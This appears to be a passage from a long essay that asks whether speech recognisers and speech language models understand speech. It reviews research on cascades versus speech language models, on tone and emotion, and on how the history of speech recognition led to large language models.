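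But none of these studies connects the two findings. Glazer and colleagues used probes to find the categories and patches to find the effect of expectations. They did not show that the categories produce the expectations. A more decisive test, which follows from Beckmann and Queloz's account, would be to strengthen a "sail" pattern in a sentence that doesn't mention a jib and in which word statistics make "sail" and "sale" equally likely. Researchers would also need to strengthen unrelated patterns by the same amount, to check that the change depended on the meaning and was not just a disturbance.

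Until someone gets such a result, the evidence suggests only that neural recognisers choose words mainly by sound, helped by expectations that can draw on much earlier words and may include some information about meaning. They cannot reliably check whether a person actually said the words they output. On the graded view, this is more understanding than a trigram recogniser has, though perhaps not much more. Those who think understanding requires fitting responses to new questions would need to test a machine that can answer them.

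## Does a recogniser joined to a large language model understand speech?

A voice assistant uses a large language model to answer questions, which a machine that only transcribes can't do. Developers connect that model to speech in two ways. In a cascade, a recogniser transcribes the speech and a separate language model replies using only the transcript. A speech language model takes the audio directly. Developers usually make one by training an existing text model further on speech, according to Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*.

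Such a model usually has the same parts as the recogniser Hy ASR 3.0, but it learns to reply rather than transcribe. *TASTE2* (2026), a technical paper on voice assistants, gives the main argument against cascades, which is that only text passes between their parts, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model.

### What the voice adds to the words

A colleague who opens an invitation and says "Great, another meeting" may be pleased or fed up. The words and their literal meaning are the same either way, but the colleague means opposite things, and tone usually shows which. Researchers call tone, rhythm, laughter and similar features of speech paralinguistic.

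Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a measure of how much such features could matter for a given question:

acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

A is the audio, T is the recogniser's transcript, and Y is the label that a listener has to work out, such as "sincere" or "sarcastic". I(A;Y), the mutual information between the audio and the label, is the number of bits by which the audio reduces uncertainty about the label. I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the transcript.

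If the colleague is equally likely to be sincere or sarcastic, a listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The transcript reads "Great, another meeting" in both cases, so it removes none of the uncertainty and I(T;Y) is 0. If the tone always makes the attitude clear, the audio removes all of it and I(A;Y) is 1, so the acoustic surplus is 1 bit. If the tone suggested the wrong attitude one time in ten, the surplus would fall to about 0.53 bits. If the question were whether the colleague had mentioned a meeting or a party, a correct transcript would answer it and the surplus would be zero.

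The surplus can't be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the audio. It can come from words as well as tone, since a recogniser may get a word wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a noisy recording in which Whisper turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model given the transcript chose the wrong object and action. A speech language model could often recover what the speaker wanted from such recordings, but it sometimes lost exact words. It once replaced "rap" with "rock", while a cascade with a correct transcript got the word right.

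### Billa's comparison of matched systems

The acoustic surplus is the most that direct access to the sound could add, though a model may fail to use it. According to Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis, when the surplus for a question is about zero, a speech language model and a cascade with the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

Earlier comparisons often paired systems that contained different language models, so any disagreement might have come from the language models and not from how the systems handled sound. Billa compared three speech language models, Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, with cascades that contained the same language model. Ultravox contains the text model Llama-3.1-8B, for example, so its matched cascade was Whisper followed by Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matched cascade.

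The systems classified news stories by topic, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered common-sense questions, all from synthetic speech. They also identified emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and sarcasm in clips from television shows, where the audio should carry more information beyond the words.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two systems always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On news topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93. With four about equally common topics, that means they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases, although three wrong topics were available. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. For example,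 both labelled a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business instead of science and technology. Other shared errors began with misrecognised words. In one common-sense question, both systems turned "a mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

Agreement was lower on common-sense questions (0.78) and positive or negative judgements (0.75), and lower still on emotion (0.52) and sarcasm (0.55). The hypothesis predicts this decline, but Ultravox's extra independence did not make it more accurate. It got 39.8% right on emotion, while the strongest cascade, which had only the words, got 51.8%.

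### Erasing text inside the model

Billa tested whether Ultravox makes something like a transcript internally by taking its activity at the audio input positions and passing it through the step that normally turns activity into output words. By the last layer, about a third of the resulting word fragments also appeared in the true transcript. Billa then gave this rough internal text to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more than the ordinary cascade did. On positive or negative judgements, it agreed with Ultravox very little (kappa 0.14), perhaps because a few keywords can reveal a topic, while losing one "not" can reverse a judgement.

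Billa next used LEACE, a method that finds the directions in a network's activity that a simple classifier could use to detect certain information, and removes them while the network runs. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy in per cent.

| | News topic | Positive or negative | Common sense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 50 |
| Nothing erased | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
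| 159 text-related directions erased | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 159 random directions erased | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |
| Pitch and loudness erased | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 53.2 |

Billa concludes that the model cannot work without its internal text, but the scores are too low to show quite that. A model that had only lost the words would still get about half of the positive or negative judgements right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the erasure stopped Ultravox from giving any usable answer. Billa kept erasing while the model generated its reply, which is also text. The control, which erased random directions, also did some damage. It barely lowered scores on news topics and positive or negative judgements, but it lowered the common-sense score by 12 points and the emotion score by more than half.

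Probes could still recover loudness well from Ultravox's last layer, and pitch to some extent, yet erasing both lowered its emotion score by only 3.1 points. The model apparently kept information about the voice but made little use of it, at least when judging emotion. Erasing pitch and loudness hurt performance more on the synthetic recordings, and Billa attributes this partly to artefacts in the synthetic voices.

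### Evidence against equivalence

Qwen2-Audio behaved less like a cascade. Its agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the three kinds of question that depend on words, but was only 0.05 on sarcasm. It identified sarcasm correctly only 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, so answering differently from the cascade did not make it more accurate.

Gemini is a stronger counterexample. It answered 68.1% of the sarcasm questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the best cascade. This suggests that it used the voice, though its language model may just be better at detecting sarcasm in words. On emotion, Gemini and the cascade scored almost the same.

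Billa acknowledges that the synthetic speech was less natural than spontaneous speech and that LEACE and the probes can detect only information that linear methods can read. The three open models were small, and all four systems are now old. Synthetic speech probably also made the cascades look better, because it is easy to transcribe. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports that a cascade answered every question about stated facts correctly when the speech was synthetic, but only 72.3% when it was natural. In one transcription error, the recogniser wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey".

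The evidence on background noise is mixed. When Billa added other voices as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the questions that depend on words, while the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on two of the three kinds. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that in Korean, Qwen2.5-Omni, the only speech language model in the comparison, did better than a roughly matched cascade at every level of noise, and its lead was wider when the noise was severe.

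### Why the same words are harder to understand as speech

A speech language model usually does worse with spoken questions than the original text model does with the same questions in writing, even when the words contain everything that matters. Cuervo and colleagues call this the text–speech understanding gap. They trained many versions of a model with 3 billion adjustable weights and measured two possible causes. The first is forgetting, which is how much training on speech changes the model's predictions from text. The second is misalignment, which is how much its predictions of the next word differ between hearing a passage and reading it.

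Differences in misalignment accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores on spoken tests. With the standard training method, more speech data made misalignment worse, because large speech collections cover far fewer subjects than text collections. It helped to train the model to make the same predictions from speech that its text-only original made from the written words. This is a sensible way to teach a model to follow spoken words, but it does little to teach it about tone, because the original received only text.

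### Emotion in the words and in the voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested how six models, five of which accept audio, use words and voice to identify emotions. Their test, LISTEN, includes neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken in different emotional tones, speech in which the words and voice match, sarcastic speech in which they conflict, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs.

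On neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's emotion from audio 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, so it used the voice to some extent, though it answered "neutral" too often. Adding the transcript raised its score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%. On laughs and sighs, the five audio models got only 15.7–22.7% right. On sarcastic speech, they could often tell that words and tone conflicted, but they labelled most of the underlying emotions as ridicule or frustration.

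The task is hard, which may partly explain why the models scored so low on emotion. Even when the words and voice conveyed the same emotion, the best score was 43.1%, on a test with up to ten possible answers, some as similar as anger and frustration. People do not always agree about tone. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026), students listened to a synthetic sentence and chose which of two replies suited the speaker's tone. Seven students who had no part in the research got between 54% and 72% right, where guessing would give 50%. Four students got 88–94% right when the speaker's emotion changed during a conversation and the right reply depended on when it changed.

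### How the models of 2026 use the voice

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured something close to the acoustic surplus. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open models the same questions twice, once with the original recording and once with a synthetic voice reading its transcript. On tasks that depend on the words, the original recording added almost nothing to accuracy. On tasks about the recording as a whole, such as identifying a speaker's emotion, it raised Gemini's accuracy by 27.7 percentage points and the open models' by an average of 9.8. On tasks that require comparing parts of a recording, such as finding the stressed word, the gains were 26.4 and 3.1 points.

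The best current models thus use the voice much more than Billa's small models did, while many open models still leave it largely unused. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe given the boundaries of two stretches of speech identified the higher-pitched one with 97.9% accuracy. The model itself answered such questions correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Peng and colleagues then trained parts of two open models further, on 219 hours of audio with questions about voices and sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the tasks that compare parts of a recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, and its accuracy on questions about words hardly changed. Its earlier failure to use the voice was therefore mostly a result of its training.

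*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also attributes a difference between models to training. The study used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles. Probes of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which have nearly identical encoders, identified the style with 82–84% accuracy. But when asked to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio recognised a whisper 1% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 94%. Qwen2.5-Omni had been trained to produce speech as well as text, and Koduru and colleagues think this made it useful for the model to keep track of tone. A third model, Chroma-4B, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

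A model can also recognise a tone when asked about it and ignore it when deciding what to do. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the roles of a 911 dispatcher, a bank officer and a recruiter of volunteers. A synthetic caller sobbed while saying that everything was fine, authorised a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, or agreed sarcastically to help at a food drive. In 59 of 60 such calls, the system acted on the words alone. Asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually answered correctly. The dispatcher's instructions described the call as short and routine, which may have encouraged the system to hang up. But when told not to rely on the words alone, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened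 transfers and still kept the line open for the sobbing caller in only one of 20 calls.

In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind on 28 current systems. The words of each call stayed the same, but the voice or background sound changed in a way that changed the correct action. Of the 23 systems that could be tested on both audio and text, 11 changed their actions in response to the sound more than a cascade that received only a transcript did. In one call, a customer agrees to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the beeping when asked, but three of them scheduled the disconnection.

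Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. One of these systems, Gemini 3.7 Flash, acted correctly on 40% of emotional calls when its instructions didn't say how to respond to the emotion. Adding a written rule and a written description of the caller's voice raised this to 83%. Both additions drew on the test's own specification, so 83% is the most that such help could achieve. Still, the result suggests that the system can work out how to respond to a caller's distress when it receives the distress as text.

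Most of these calls were synthetic, and an automatic judge that agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips had approved most of them. But when Mangla tested listeners on some of the recordings, they identified the intended sound or emotion 78% of the time. About 20 volunteers who played the same role averaged 0.61 on the calls they answered, while the cascade and the median system each scored 0.34. The volunteers had been told that the voice mattered, which probably helped them.

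### The recogniser as an ear

Someone who thinks these systems understand speech can treat the recogniser as the system's ear. An ear need not understand anything, and the systems reply to Searle likewise credits understanding to the whole system rather than to each part. On this view, even if Pullum is right that recognisers understand nothing, the system could still understand speech, because the language model does the understanding. A better recogniser might also be enough to deal with tone. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a text model that receives the words together with a compact signal for intonation and rhythm. With roughly 1,000 hours of training audio, it did better than the other speech models in the comparison at judging emotion, gender, age and accent.

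The other reading is that the language model understands text, if it understands anything, and that the system as a whole is partly deaf to speech. Bramwell's patient, who could not understand a spoken question until she had written it down and read it, worked as a cascade does, and both readings fit her. She found out what people were asking her, but she could not understand speech. Her difficulty was with the meanings of spoken words, however, whereas a cascade loses the tone.

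For most requests, the words are enough, so whether the system understands speech depends on whether the language model understands text. When the speaker's voice changes the meaning, evidence from 2026 suggests that most systems miss some of what the voice conveys, though how much they miss varies widely.

On Turing's account, understanding means responding as someone who understood would. This supports the first reading as long as the words are enough, and a cascade can then count as understanding as much as a speech language model can. But a recruiter who signs up a caller who is mocking the idea has not responded appropriately, however accurate the transcript. Norvig's account leads to the same division. If a listener's task is to infer what the speaker most likely meant, a cascade discards some of the evidence, and the systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested gave that evidence almost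 no weight in their decisions.

Beckmann and Queloz's account gives the second reading its most detailed support. They require an internal state to help explain a system's success, and the pitch information in Gemma-4 did not while the model's answers were no better than guessing. On the grounding account, a speech language model has a small advantage over a cascade. Qwen2.5-Omni can connect the word "whisper" with the sound of whispering, while the language model in a cascade has only text about whispers. Speech input does not help either system connect the word "sail" with actual sails.

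Searle would reject both readings. In the dictation version of his Chinese room, a cascade adds a second room with another person who knows no Chinese. That person matches the characters from the first room against another rulebook and hands back a reply. Sheets describing the speaker's tone would give both people more symbols to match.

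## Does machine transcription solve any of the original AI problem?

The original AI problem was to build a machine with general intelligence, including the use of language. Its two best-known statements date from the 1950s, and neither includes transcription as a goal.

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game and ended by asking how to build a machine that could play it. He estimated that writing a program to match an adult mind might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested programming something more like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Many people favoured starting its education with an abstract activity such as chess. Others might prefer to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child,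 by pointing to things and naming them. Turing wasn't sure which was right, but he thought researchers should try both.

In Turing's plan, a machine would use hearing to learn English, so one that could only write down what it heard would be at the start of its education. Turing didn't think any particular sense was essential. He cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in infancy, and whose education showed that teaching can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. A speech recogniser doesn't meet that condition, because it takes in speech but can't reply.

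Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people. The study was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its aim was to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Its seven topics included networks of artificial neurons and creativity, but not speech.

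The Dartmouth proposal treats using language as something close to reasoning. It speculates that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and that forming a generalisation means adopting a new word together with rules about which sentences imply which. Someone who has learned "jib" in this sense can infer "A sail was ripped" from "The jib was ripped", but a machine can write "jib" correctly without being able to do that. Transcription comes closer to another of the proposal's topics, forming abstractions from sensory data. A recogniser that treats thousands of different noises as the same "b" has formed such an abstraction, so it has solved a small part of the Dartmouth problem.

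### Why AI researchers cared about speech

Arthur Samuel, who had argued for the voice typewriter in 1973, predicted in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Speech Recognition and other Esoteric Uses of Computers* (1975), that speech recognition would do more than anything else to bring computers to ordinary people. He imagined a computer acting as a private secretary that would type letters, keep track of a bank balance, order groceries and remember a mother-in-law's birthday. Cost kept people away from computers, and so did the abbreviated language they had to type, which he called "mumbo jumbo". He expected that once people could talk to computers, designers would face pressure to build systems that took instructions in ordinary English. Speech recognition would thus create demand for machines that understood language, but would not itself provide the understanding.

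In the same talk, Samuel moved closer to Pierce's view. He had written in 1973 that transcription was much easier than understanding, but he now said that the recognition work of the 1950s had failed partly because "the problem was rather that of speech understanding". His evidence was that when telephone companies tested their equipment by reading nonsense syllables to trained operators, the operators scored surprisingly low even on the best lines. But nonsense syllables remove the vocabulary as well as the meaning, which weakens this evidence. A statistical recogniser has a vocabulary, and people can recognise nonsense sentences when the words are real and clearly spoken.

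Samuel also explained that he took McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" to mean getting computers to do things that we assume, "rightly or wrongly", people use their intelligence to do. In his view, the term was never meant to suggest that the computer was intelligent. By this definition, a machine that transcribes speech is doing AI whether or not it understands what is said, but its success doesn't show whether it is intelligent.

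### AI-complete problems and the AI effect

Pierce claimed that a machine could not do this task without general intelligence. Programmers later called such tasks *AI-complete*. According to the 1993 entry for the term in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a problem is AI-complete if solving it requires a machine with human-level intelligence, as understanding and speaking a language as well as a person would. Such problems may look separate from the rest of AI, but every attempt to solve them up to that time had failed for lack of context and "intelligence".

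The term "AI-complete", which Fanya Montalvo coined in the 1980s, imitates "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in this class is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. By analogy, transcription would be AI-complete if we could turn any other problem that needs intelligence into a transcription problem.

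In casual American speech, "can" and "can't" often sound alike. If a marine biologist says over a bad line that whales can't breathe under water, and the sound doesn't show which word it was, a transcriber who knows about whales will get it right. The sentence could just as well be about tax law or number theory, so a correct transcript may depend on knowledge of almost anything. A machine that never made a mistake on sentences like these would have to know a great deal.

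However, this only works if the speaker knows the answer and tells the truth. A transcriber's job is to write what the speaker said, so if a child says that whales can breathe under water, a machine that "corrects" this has made an error. Sentences that can't be transcribed correctly without knowledge of the world are also rare, since the sound or the nearby words are usually enough to identify the right word. A machine could get half of these sentences wrong and still have a very low word error rate. Transcribing about as well as a typist is therefore not AI-complete, though perfect transcription may be close to it.

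The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task AI once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck saw it throughout the field's history, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained that once people understand how a system works, they call it mere computation. Transcription seems to be a good example, since people once regarded it as a sign of intelligence and now treat it as an ordinary phone feature.

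Enthusiasts for AI cite the effect to accuse sceptics of changing the test after a machine passes it. But sceptics may have learned from the machine's success that the task required less than people had thought. Samuel had already written in 1973 that a machine could transcribe speech without establishing what it meant, so that view is not an excuse invented after machines succeeded. Pullum had believed that transcribing conversation required grammatical analysis. When a machine did it, he could have concluded that the machine had somehow learned grammar, but he concluded that grammar was unnecessary. Only evidence about how the machine works, not the date he changed his mind, could show whether he was right.

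### Three ways to answer Pierce

Machines now transcribe speech well, so we can accept that they have something like a native speaker's intelligence, reject Pierce's claim that a general typewriter would need that intelligence, or deny that anyone has built such a typewriter.

The best case that the machines have the intelligence comes from recognisers such as Hy ASR 3.0, which contain a large language model. Such models have learned from more text than anyone could read, and in other products they converse about nearly any subject. Pierce might have felt vindicated that engineers now build transcription systems with them. But the case also requires that this intelligence be responsible for the good transcripts. Researchers could test this by giving the same recogniser several language models that predict ordinary text equally well but differ in how well they reason, then checking whether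 the ones that reason better make fewer mistakes. The studies that relate error rates to perplexity don't settle the matter, since perplexity measures prediction. The recognisers of 2016 and 2017 also count against this answer, because they used much simpler language models and still came close to human accuracy on calls between strangers.

Some of the people who built recognisers make the best case against Pierce's claim. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall that a 1971 study group under Allen Newell listed six levels of knowledge that a recogniser would need, from the acoustic to the semantic. People expected that using the higher levels might require breakthroughs in AI. Unlike the Hearsay systems, which used separate modules, Dragon and its successors nested the levels, so that a model of sentences contained models of words, which contained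 models of sounds. Huang and colleagues write that a hidden Markov process turned out to be able to represent every level reasonably well.

Linguists objected that no natural language is a Markov process, in which only the current state affects what comes next. Huang and colleagues answer that the model doesn't assume language is one, because the designer can add hidden states to record anything earlier in the sentence that matters. They also report that the basic algorithms had hardly changed in 40 years, while the computing power available for training had grown about a millionfold and the training text had grown to trillions of words. If an old and simple method mostly needed more data, transcription didn't require a breakthrough in AI.

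This is persuasive about how the field progressed, but it doesn't fully refute Pierce. Recognisers had not caught up with people by 2014, and Huang and colleagues themselves wrote that language models could not consistently tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. Refuting him would take a machine that clearly has no grasp of meaning but transcribes ordinary conversation as well as people do. A trigram recogniser would be ideal, but the recognisers that came close to human accuracy also used neural networks, and how much those networks understand is in dispute.

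The remaining answer is that nobody has built the general typewriter. Recognisers still get many words wrong at dinner parties, and some invent sentences during silence. Huang and colleagues complained that their systems lacked "the wisdom of Socrates", because the systems couldn't detect when a word was unknown to them. They suggested comparing what the sound alone indicates with what the language model expects, and treating a large mismatch as a warning. Whisper's invented sentences show that newer systems still have this problem.

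Anyone who gives this answer has to say what would count as a general typewriter, or no machine could ever qualify. The standard can't be perfection, because careful human transcribers disagree on about 4% of words in telephone calls. A fair standard would be to match a native speaker in every setting where native speakers do well. To support Pierce, any gap between the machine and a native speaker must also come from understanding rather than hearing. IBM's 2017 test on calls between friends, where the best transcriber beat the machine by 3.5 percentage points, is the sort of evidence required. However, the transcribers could replay the recordings, and machines have improved since.

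Pierce seems to have been wrong about most speech. He may have been right about sentences like the one about whales, where only knowledge of the subject can settle which word was said, but a machine can get many of those wrong and still transcribe speech well.

### A forecast from 2010

Robert Fortner's essay "Rest in Peas", which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2010, says that speech recognition was originally expected to lead to artificial intelligence, but that AI "has become prerequisite to understanding speech". Fortner wrote that we have neither.

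We can now check this forecast. In his essay, Fortner reported that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people. More data and faster computers had made no difference, and DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. He called the approach of the previous two decades a dead end. When leading researchers proposed to study and imitate how people process language, he took this as an admission that AI had to come first.

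A columnist in the trade magazine Speech Technology disagreed at once. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared Fortner's argument to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the Moon. The comparison was a fair criticism of Fortner's standard, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it didn't answer his point about the plateau.

The plateau ended within a few years. By 2014 Huang and colleagues had reported large falls in error after engineers replaced part of the acoustic model with deep neural networks, and by 2017 recognisers were nearly as accurate as people at transcribing calls between strangers. Nobody had first built a machine that understood language, and the new networks did not model how the brain processes speech. The forecast was therefore wrong in the sense Fortner intended. It could be counted as right because people now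 call deep neural networks AI, but that would reduce it to the claim that speech recognition needed a better technique.

Fortner did identify a lasting weakness. A recogniser that favours common phrases tends to replace an unusual word with a familiar one that sounds similar, and the unusual word often carries the meaning. His example was "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as "serve as the installation". Whisper still wrote "white rice" for some speakers who said "white lice".

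### How the field chose easier problems

Kenneth Church, who took part in the change, describes the neglect of grammar and meaning as a choice, whereas Fortner treated it as a failure. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Church recalls that by the end of the 1980s computational linguists had been "banging" their heads on AI-complete problems and on words that depend on other words far away in the sentence. Funding for AI had collapsed, but more text was available than ever before. Church and his colleagues argued that doing something simple with it was better than doing nothing. They took up tasks such as labelling the part of speech of each word, which he calls "low hanging fruit". The IBM speech group helped lead this movement.

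Church says he and his colleagues had only wanted their work to be included. A small workshop they started in 1993 grew into one of the field's major conferences, which soon had little room for other kinds of work. He defends the original decision to set aside distant dependencies, because attempts to handle them usually corrected a few unusual sentences and spoiled more ordinary ones, much as IBM had found when it tried to improve on trigrams.

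Church worried that students no longer learned what the simple methods couldn't do. He found no mention of Pierce in three leading textbooks, and little about the criticisms that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had made of early neural networks in 1969. Their central criticism concerned programs that give each feature a fixed weight and add up the weights. Church illustrates it with comments about AT&T that its telephone operators had collected. A dismissive term such as "Mickey Mouse" was bad for the company if the customer was describing AT&T, but good if the customer was describing a competitor. Praise had the opposite effect. No fixed weights for "praise or insult" and "AT&T or competitor" can give the right answer in all four cases.

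Church thought Pierce would have objected that clever shortcuts distracted researchers from the main scientific questions. Church expected the easy problems to run out, leaving a new generation to deal with long-distance dependencies, and he wanted students to learn enough linguistics to do so. He also drew a pendulum swinging between statistics and rules every twenty years, with a possible return to rules in the 2010s.

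Church was right that the limits would matter, but engineers overcame them with larger neural networks rather than by returning to hand-written rules. Networks with extra layers between input and output can solve the AT&T problem, as he acknowledged, and networks that take in a long stretch of text can use a clue like "jib" many words later. They learned to do this from data, with little of the linguistics he wanted to teach.

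### From speech recognition to large language models

The speech group at IBM had introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity" to describe one part of a recogniser and the difficulty of its task. In 1987, Jelinek recounts, some of the group began to apply the same method to translation. They imagined that a French speaker really thinks in English, and that the thought comes out in French after passing through a noisy channel. The program looks for the English sentence E that maximises

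P(F|E) × P(E)

where F is the French sentence. Apart from the letters, this is the rule for recognising speech. The group trained the program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. When they submitted their first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected the paper with the comment, "The crude force of computers is not science."

P(E) is a language model, and it works the same way whether the rest of the formula deals with sound or with French, so it can help with any task whose output is English. Huang and colleagues noted in 2014 that neural networks were already making better language models than counts of word strings. Developers then trained much larger networks on much more text. They first train today's large language models to predict the next fragment of a text from everything before it, then train them further to answer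 questions and follow instructions. Most current general AI systems are built on such models.

Fortner's discarded story, in which speech recognition would lead to artificial intelligence, has therefore partly come true. Turing had suggested that a machine could learn English by listening and having things named for it, but listening contributed little. The language model, which engineers had added to help speech recognizers guess words, proved far more important. IBM doesn't deserve all the credit. Claude Shannon, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth project, had founded the information theory on which IBM's group relied, and neural networks had a separate history. But the group showed that predicting words from large amounts of text was useful, and gave engineers a standard way to measure progress.

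### Did the machines have to learn to understand after all?

This history is more complicated than a victory for the people who left meaning out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a collection of text contains the eight times table, from "one eight is eight" to "twelve eights are ninety-six". A trigram model completing "seven eights are" uses only "eights are". If it gives equal probability to the eleven products that can follow, its perplexity at this point is 11. A model that also uses "seven" and has learned the table can give "fifty-six" a probability close to 1, so its perplexity is close to 1.

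A model that knows multiplication therefore scores better on perplexity, the measure that IBM devised for speech. A large enough network could memorise this table, but no table covers every sum someone might write, and a model will predict new sums better if it learns the procedure, as with Norvig's formula for handshakes. Knowing facts about ships or hospitals also improves the score wherever those facts affect which word comes next. A developer who keeps trying to lower perplexity is in effect trying to give the model more and more of the knowledge that the field had set aside.

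Those who favoured statistics were right that nobody needed to write this knowledge into the machine. Earlier attempts to supply it by hand had gone badly. Fortner describes MindNet, a Microsoft project that linked words through their dictionary definitions. Given "The driver struck the ball", it could connect "driver" to golf through "ball", but it had no good way to tell whether the sentence meant that a car had hit a group of people at a dance. Microsoft shelved the project in 2005.

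Critics of the statistical approach were right that counting neighbouring words would never be enough. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it can't use a "seven" that came earlier, however much text it has. Both sides can claim some support because they were arguing about different things. We can know that a machine learned from statistics without knowing what it learned. A network may multiply correctly or know that a jib is a sail, but whether it understands those things still depends on which account of understanding one accepts.

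### How much of the original problem is left

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tries to measure how far AI systems have come towards it. The researchers took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and tested two OpenAI models on tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people.

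| Ability (maximum score) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (4%) | 0% | 4% |
| All hearing and speaking, including transcription (10%) | 0% | 6% |
| Reading and writing (10%) | 6% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems (10%) | 0% | 7% |
| Storing new long-term memories (10%) | 0% | 0% |
| Total for all ten abilities (100%) | 27% | 57% |

On this scale, a machine that could only transcribe, but did so perfectly, would score 4%. GPT-4 scored 27% without processing any sound, so a machine can have considerable general ability without being able to transcribe. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement, but transcription would be a small part of the total under any sensible choice.

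GPT-5 got full marks for transcription but none for hearing and manipulating individual speech sounds, which was tested by questions such as whether the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Few people who can take dictation would find that hard. A system can evidently transcribe speech very well without the other abilities we would expect in a person who could do the same.

These scores date from October 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so they probably understate what current systems can do. The zero for long-term memory is still informative about how these models were made. Turing wanted a machine that would begin with little, learn from a teacher and keep what it learned. GPT-5 learned most of what it knew from text before anyone spoke to it, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could not retain new experiences as a pupil does.
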